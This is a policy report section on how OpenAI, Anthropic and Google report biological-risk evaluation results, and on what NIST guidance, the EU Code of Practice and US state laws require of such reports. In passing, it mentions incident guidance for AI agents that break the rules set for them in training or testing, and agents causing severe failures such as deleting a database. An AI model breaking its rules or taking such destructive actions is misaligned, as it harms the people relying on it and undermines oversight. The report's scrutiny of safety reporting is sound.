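The table below, a small check made for this reference, records five details that a reader would need about the virology test in one report each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It relies on the Future of Life Institute's summaries of the reports, which describe what each company tested but don't list every detail, so "not mentioned" doesn't mean that the company left the detail out of its report.

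| Detail | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 350 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Confidence interval | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Human baseline | Not mentioned for this test | Expert scores, but not clear for which tests | Not mentioned for this test |
| State of the safeguards | Outside testers got a version with fewer refusals; not mentioned for OpenAI's own test | Several versions, some without refusal training | Not mentioned |
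| Decision rule | Scores set in advance for some tests, but not clearly for this one | Not mentioned for this test | An alert threshold, with experts judging the evidence as a whole |

The summaries show what a report contains more reliably than what it lacks. OpenAI gave human baselines for at least two other biology tests. One has 108 questions on laboratory protocols and a baseline from 19 people with PhDs. The other, TroubleshootingBench, has three questions on each of 52 protocols. OpenAI compares the model's score on it with the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores, 36.4%.

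That is much more context than Google gave for Gemini 2.5 Pro a year earlier, when it compared the model only with its predecessors. But the baseline is the experts' 80th percentile, which only two or three of the 12 exceeded, so a model could beat most of them and still fall short. A reader who mistook 36.4% for the experts' average would underestimate such a model. With 156 questions, a score near 36% also has a 95% confidence interval of about 7.5 points in each direction, or more if answers to the three questions on each protocol tend to be right or wrong together.

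At least one company gives several of these details together. Anthropic's July report on Claude Opus 5 presents its virology results with a human baseline, a threshold for a notable result and the state of the safeguards.

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google referred readers to an earlier document on Gemini 3 Pro for more detail about its tests. This saves repetition, but readers have to work out which parts still apply. Google also changed the model after the final round of safety tests, though it described the changes. OpenAI and Anthropic released the same versions they had tested.

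A company may also explain a decision about a new model by comparing it with the previous one. In the opening summary of its September report on Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic explains why it doesn't treat the model as able to help create new biological weapons. It says the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and hadn't improved on several weaknesses that had led it to conclude that Mythos 5.1 didn't reach the same threshold. The explanation is clear, but the summary gives no score or human baseline to support it. To judge how close Opus 5.5 came to the threshold, a reader also needs to know how close Mythos 5.1 was.

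All three companies have released newer flagship models since the reports in the table. According to TecAdmin, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra came out between 9 and 17 November 2026. The check therefore describes practice in the first half of the year, and the companies' newer reports may be better or worse.

### Longer reports, but not the same ones

Published reports can be long. Campsie and colleagues collected 22 model and system cards containing about 476,000 words. Those called system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or roughly two hours of reading. Some companies devote most of that space to capability scores and others to safety tests or the model's behaviour, so two long reports may have few results in common.

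Leading models now score near the top of many old tests, so companies have good reason to introduce new ones. But each replacement interrupts the series of comparable results. A developer that retires a benchmark could run its next model on both the old test and the new one, so that readers can relate the two sets of scores.

### Have developers adopted a format?

STREAM is voluntary, and it is unclear whether any developer has publicly committed to following it. A public commitment would help outsiders hold a company to the criteria, particularly if the company explained each one it chose not to meet. The three companies could improve their reports without such a commitment, since they met some of the criteria before the standard existed.

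Evaluation Cards requires less of developers but also has fields for voluntary disclosure. One records whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, and another holds a link to a plan registered before the test. In June 2026, both fields were empty for every benchmark that Reuel and colleagues had collected. They had only just introduced the system, so developers had had little time to fill in the first field. The lack of links in the second is more informative, because testers could have registered plans and published links to them long before the site existed.

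## What do laws and official guidance ask for?

Developers have been slow to commit to a reporting format. Governments could require one, but so far have done so only in part. Official guidance covers uncertainty and baselines, but it is voluntary. US state laws bind the largest developers but contain almost nothing about how to present a figure. The EU's code of practice comes closest to both binding developers and covering how to present figures, although the details it calls for go to a regulator and may never become public.

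### NIST's draft guidance

In January 2026, NIST released a draft, AI 800-2, on testing language models and AI agents with automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. The practices are mainly for technical staff who run tests, whether they work for a developer, a customer or an outside evaluator. NIST took comments until 31 March and doesn't appear to have published a final version.

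The last part of the draft covers how to analyze and report results. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that evaluators should say how uncertain a score is, using confidence intervals or standard errors. They should also share details of the test, consider giving results for individual questions as well as the average, and limit their claims to what the test measured.

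For the invented virology test, that would mean reporting the 56% with its interval and describing it as a score on questions about failed experiments, not as proof of expert-level knowledge of biology. The draft also warns that an interval may not account for the prompt format or the test environment, so even a well-calculated interval can understate the uncertainty.

In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, NIST staff members Keller, Steed and Bergman write that many evaluations have no human or other non-AI baseline, and that some leave out error bars. They consider baselines necessary for interpreting results accurately, but list how to choose an appropriate one as an open research question.

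### What commenters wanted NIST to add

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft pays too little attention to reliability. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly.

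An average success rate can hide this problem. Suppose two agents each complete 70% of tasks. The first always succeeds on the same 70% and fails on the rest. The second has a 70% chance of success on each attempt at any task. If both attempt every task five times, the first succeeds all five times on 70% of the tasks, and the second on about 17% (0.7⁵). A company could give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but it would have to check everything the second one did.

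The researchers therefore want evaluators to run each task several times and report how much the results vary. They also want reports to cover the severity of failures, since returning an answer in the wrong format matters much less than deleting a database. These are sensible requests for agents that will work unsupervised, but five runs cost five times as much as one. The researchers also call their findings preliminary because they used only a few benchmarks.

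In *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a coalition of 18 civil rights and civil society organisations led by the National Fair Housing Alliance asks NIST to include tests for discrimination and to have results broken down by characteristics such as race, sex and disability. The alliance had tested whether language models steer homebuyers towards different areas according to race. It concluded that a well-run test can miss the most important harms if nobody thought to measure them.

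The request is similar to the original purpose of model cards, which was to show gaps in performance between groups. If a system is right for 97% of the people in a group that makes up 90% of its users, and for 77% of everyone else, its overall accuracy is 95%. A confidence interval around the 95% wouldn't show the 20-point gap.

The coalition also wants mandatory monitoring after release for systems used in areas such as housing and lending, but a voluntary guide can't require that. NIST could still recommend the breakdown by group, and a public agency could then require it in a purchasing contract.

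### International guidance that stops before interpretation

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, published guidance that builds on NIST's draft. *Best Practice* is for third-party evaluators who use existing automated tests, and it is also voluntary.

The document says that baselines "should themselves be statistically robust", and that they help show whether a score of 10% is strong or poor. It tells evaluators to report uncertainty, the reasoning effort, the hosting service and whether safeguards were on. It also says they should try out prompts and settings on one set of questions and calculate the final score on another, because tuning on the scored questions will probably make the score too high.

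Following that last recommendation makes the final score less precise. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests keeping 20–30% of the questions for that score. If an evaluator keeps 50 questions out of 200, the margin of error for a score of 56% doubles from about 7 percentage points to about 14. The wider interval is probably still preferable, since the narrower one would be centered on an inflated score.

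The network's guidance excludes the interpretation of results, so an evaluator could follow every recommendation and still not say whether a score of 56% is worrying. It also excludes uplift studies, expert assessments, attempts to bypass safeguards, and most of what is specific to agents. Developers rely on these kinds of evidence when they decide whether a model has reached a risk threshold, so the guidance is more useful for reporting benchmark results than for making that decision.

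### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act binds companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. Companies whose models carry systemic risk, which broadly means the most capable models, must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to show compliance. Companies can decline to sign the code, but they must still obey the Act.

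The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaches of the Act, so leaving out one confidence interval wouldn't automatically lead to one.

Companies that sign the Code's Safety and Security chapter send a model report to the Commission's AI Office. The report must contain the results of all evaluations that matter for understanding a systemic risk, and explain how the company ran and scored them and how it elicited the model's best performance. It must also compare the scores with human baselines "where applicable", and across model versions and test settings. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each of these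 evaluations.

The Code therefore requires companies to give baselines, although "where applicable" leaves room for argument. It also requires them to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for considering a model safe would no longer hold. None of the three 2025 model reports that Reed and colleagues graded against STREAM included a concrete statement of this kind.

The Code deals with uncertainty less directly. As the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes, Appendix 3 requires evaluations to demonstrate three qualities:

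- Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test as the company ran it, and isn't due to chance or a faulty method.
- External validity means that the result is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test.
- Reproducibility means that someone who repeats the test with the same model, data and settings gets a consistent result.

A single run of 50 virology questions would be weak on internal validity. Under the Code, evidence of internal validity can include a large enough sample and a measure of statistical significance. A confidence interval is an obvious way to provide some of that evidence, but no rule requires one for every score. A written test of laboratory skills also raises doubts about external validity, because making a virus takes manual skill as well.

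The public may see little of this, because signatories have to publish a summary of the model report only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary can omit sensitive information and needs only a high-level description of the results, so a company could give the AI Office a careful comparison with human experts and leave it out of what it publishes.

### California, New York and Illinois

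California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part.

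SB 53 doesn't require developers to give a baseline, a confidence interval or the number of questions in a test. It sets no minimum level of detail for a "result", so a statement that the model stayed below the developer's thresholds might be enough. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) explains that late amendments brought the act closer to California's law, and that it uses the same computing and revenue limits. Pozza and colleagues say a developer can include the required information in an ordinary system card or model card, and may redact trade secrets and security details. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* describes the main duties but does not mention baselines, statistical uncertainty or denominators.

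New York's penalties for large developers can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Private individuals can't sue under the act. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has also set up a research centre to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help review the companies' frameworks. The centre's staff could ask for a missing baseline even though the law doesn't mention one.

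Both laws have two other rules that could improve how developers report figures. One requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This makes it harder to revise a risk threshold quietly. But the rule covers the framework, not every cutoff score in a model report, so it might not have applied when two of Anthropic's 2026 reports used different "high concern" cutoffs.

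The other rule forbids certain false or misleading statements. Suppose a large developer announced that its model "can't match virologists" because it scored 46% in the invented test, without mentioning that the model had refused eight questions. The attorney general could argue that this statement misled people about a catastrophic risk. In California, the developer could reply that the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. Courts would have to decide how much context a true figure needs, and reporting standards such as STREAM could help them judge what is reasonable.

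Illinois' SB 315 also starts in 2027. According to The Paypers, it has similar requirements and adds independent audits of safety compliance. How much these audits improve the reporting of figures will probably depend on what the developer has promised. An auditor can point out a missing confidence interval if the developer's framework commits to publishing them, but has much less to check if the framework is vague.

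All of these duties concern very large harms. In New York, according to Pozza and colleagues, a catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The reporting duties therefore don't cover a coding score in a launch post or Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its research. They also don't cover OpenAI's estimate that 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, although it concerns far more than 50 people.

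### Incident reports without denominators

The laws also require companies to report serious incidents, with different deadlines and recipients.

| Rules | Usual deadline | Who receives the report | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No regular summary |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An annual summary from 2027, without company names |
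| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | An annual summary |

In California and New York, a company has only 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

None of the duties described here requires a company to report exposure, such as how many people used the model or how many test runs the company carried out. A California report has to give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The EU's Code asks for more, including the chain of events, the root cause and any related patterns, such as data on near misses. That could help the AI Office judge whether an event was isolated, but the rate of near misses can't be calculated without exposure figures.

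The number of users matters less for a single report than for an annual total. An investigator doesn't need it to find out how someone stole a model, but without it, a rise in New York's annual total doesn't show that the risk per user has risen.

Incident totals from different jurisdictions won't be comparable either. If thieves copy a model and nobody gets hurt, the theft is reportable under the EU's Code but not as an incident under California's law, which counts such thefts only when they cause death or injury. Mistaken reports may also raise New York's count, because companies have only 72 hours to report once they have reason to believe that an incident occurred. Companies can amend their reports, and the state will need to say whether its annual total includes those they later correct.

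California's separate law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires reporting that is much closer to the mental health figures. As enacted in 2025, it makes operators report from July 2027 how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year. The state will publish the data. The law doesn't require operators to report the number of users or conversations, so readers won't be able to calculate a rate.

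Federal guidance on incidents is voluntary. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA issued ten practices for incidents in which AI agents break the rules set for them during training or testing. The recommended steps include notifying the government, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

Such guidance could become binding on a company indirectly. New York lets a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated for this purpose. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a developer that chooses this route but doesn't follow the federal document violates New York's act.

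### Telling a regulator and telling the public

A regulator can receive details that would be dangerous to publish, and it can ask for whatever is missing. If a company reports three incidents, the regulator can ask how many test runs there were, while a reader of the annual summary can't. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, large developers in New York also have to file quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks with the state office rather than post them on a website.

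There are good reasons to keep some of this confidential. IAPS suggests that indicators of threats from a company's own staff should go mainly to regulators, since publishing them could show an insider where the defences are weak. Companies may also be more candid if their reports won't be published. Princeton University cites the US aviation system, where anonymous reports have contributed to large improvements in safety.

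But confidential reporting helps the public only if the regulator has the time and expertise to examine what it receives. Outside researchers found many of the faults this report has described in published figures, including the mismatched harnesses behind OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with its rivals. They couldn't have found them if the scores had gone only to a government office. Regulators could keep sensitive details private and still publish more useful totals, such as the number of incidents with a rough range for the number of users or test runs.

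### Should the law prescribe a format?

The main argument for a mandatory format is that voluntary reports have been incomplete. A developer that publishes a wide confidence interval or an unflattering human baseline may look worse than a rival that publishes neither. Requiring both developers to publish them would remove that disadvantage. A common format would also let readers compare companies, which is difficult while each one chooses its own tests, settings and comparisons.

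The main objection is that the science isn't ready. Keller and colleagues treat the best practices for reporting AI evaluations as an open question. A law written now could make a poor method permanent. For example, if a legislature had required the usual formula for confidence intervals, companies would have to keep using it even where NIST has since found that another method gives narrower intervals that are still valid.

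Companies might also tailor their models to whatever the form measures. NFHA warns that developers often end up optimising their models for an evaluation framework, which is a reason to choose a framework carefully before making it compulsory. Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the state laws described here, because their heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. These companies can afford to record details such as the number of questions in a test.

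The objection that the science is immature is strong against laws that prescribe particular tests, baselines or statistical methods, but much weaker against a duty to disclose what the testers did. A company already knows how many questions and runs the test included, which version of the model was tested, what state the safeguards were in and, if there was no human baseline, why not. It can report these facts whichever statistical method turns out to be best.

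Even a list of facts can become outdated, as when a developer stops letting users set the temperature. A regulator could update such a list more easily than a legislature. New York's act lets its new office make rules, so the office may be able to add some of these details without a new law. It is uncertain, though, how far that power extends to the content of model reports.

Congress may also replace the state rules. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to publish information about them, report incidents and undergo independent review. An earlier draft of the federal package would have made large developers disclose "what risks were assessed, the results, and what steps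 were taken", as *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) puts it. That is close to what California already requires, and it also leaves unclear what counts as a result.

The bill's sponsor hoped for a hearing in November, but the midterm elections that month gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is still unclear what form the new majority's work on AI will take, and that the states may move faster. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.
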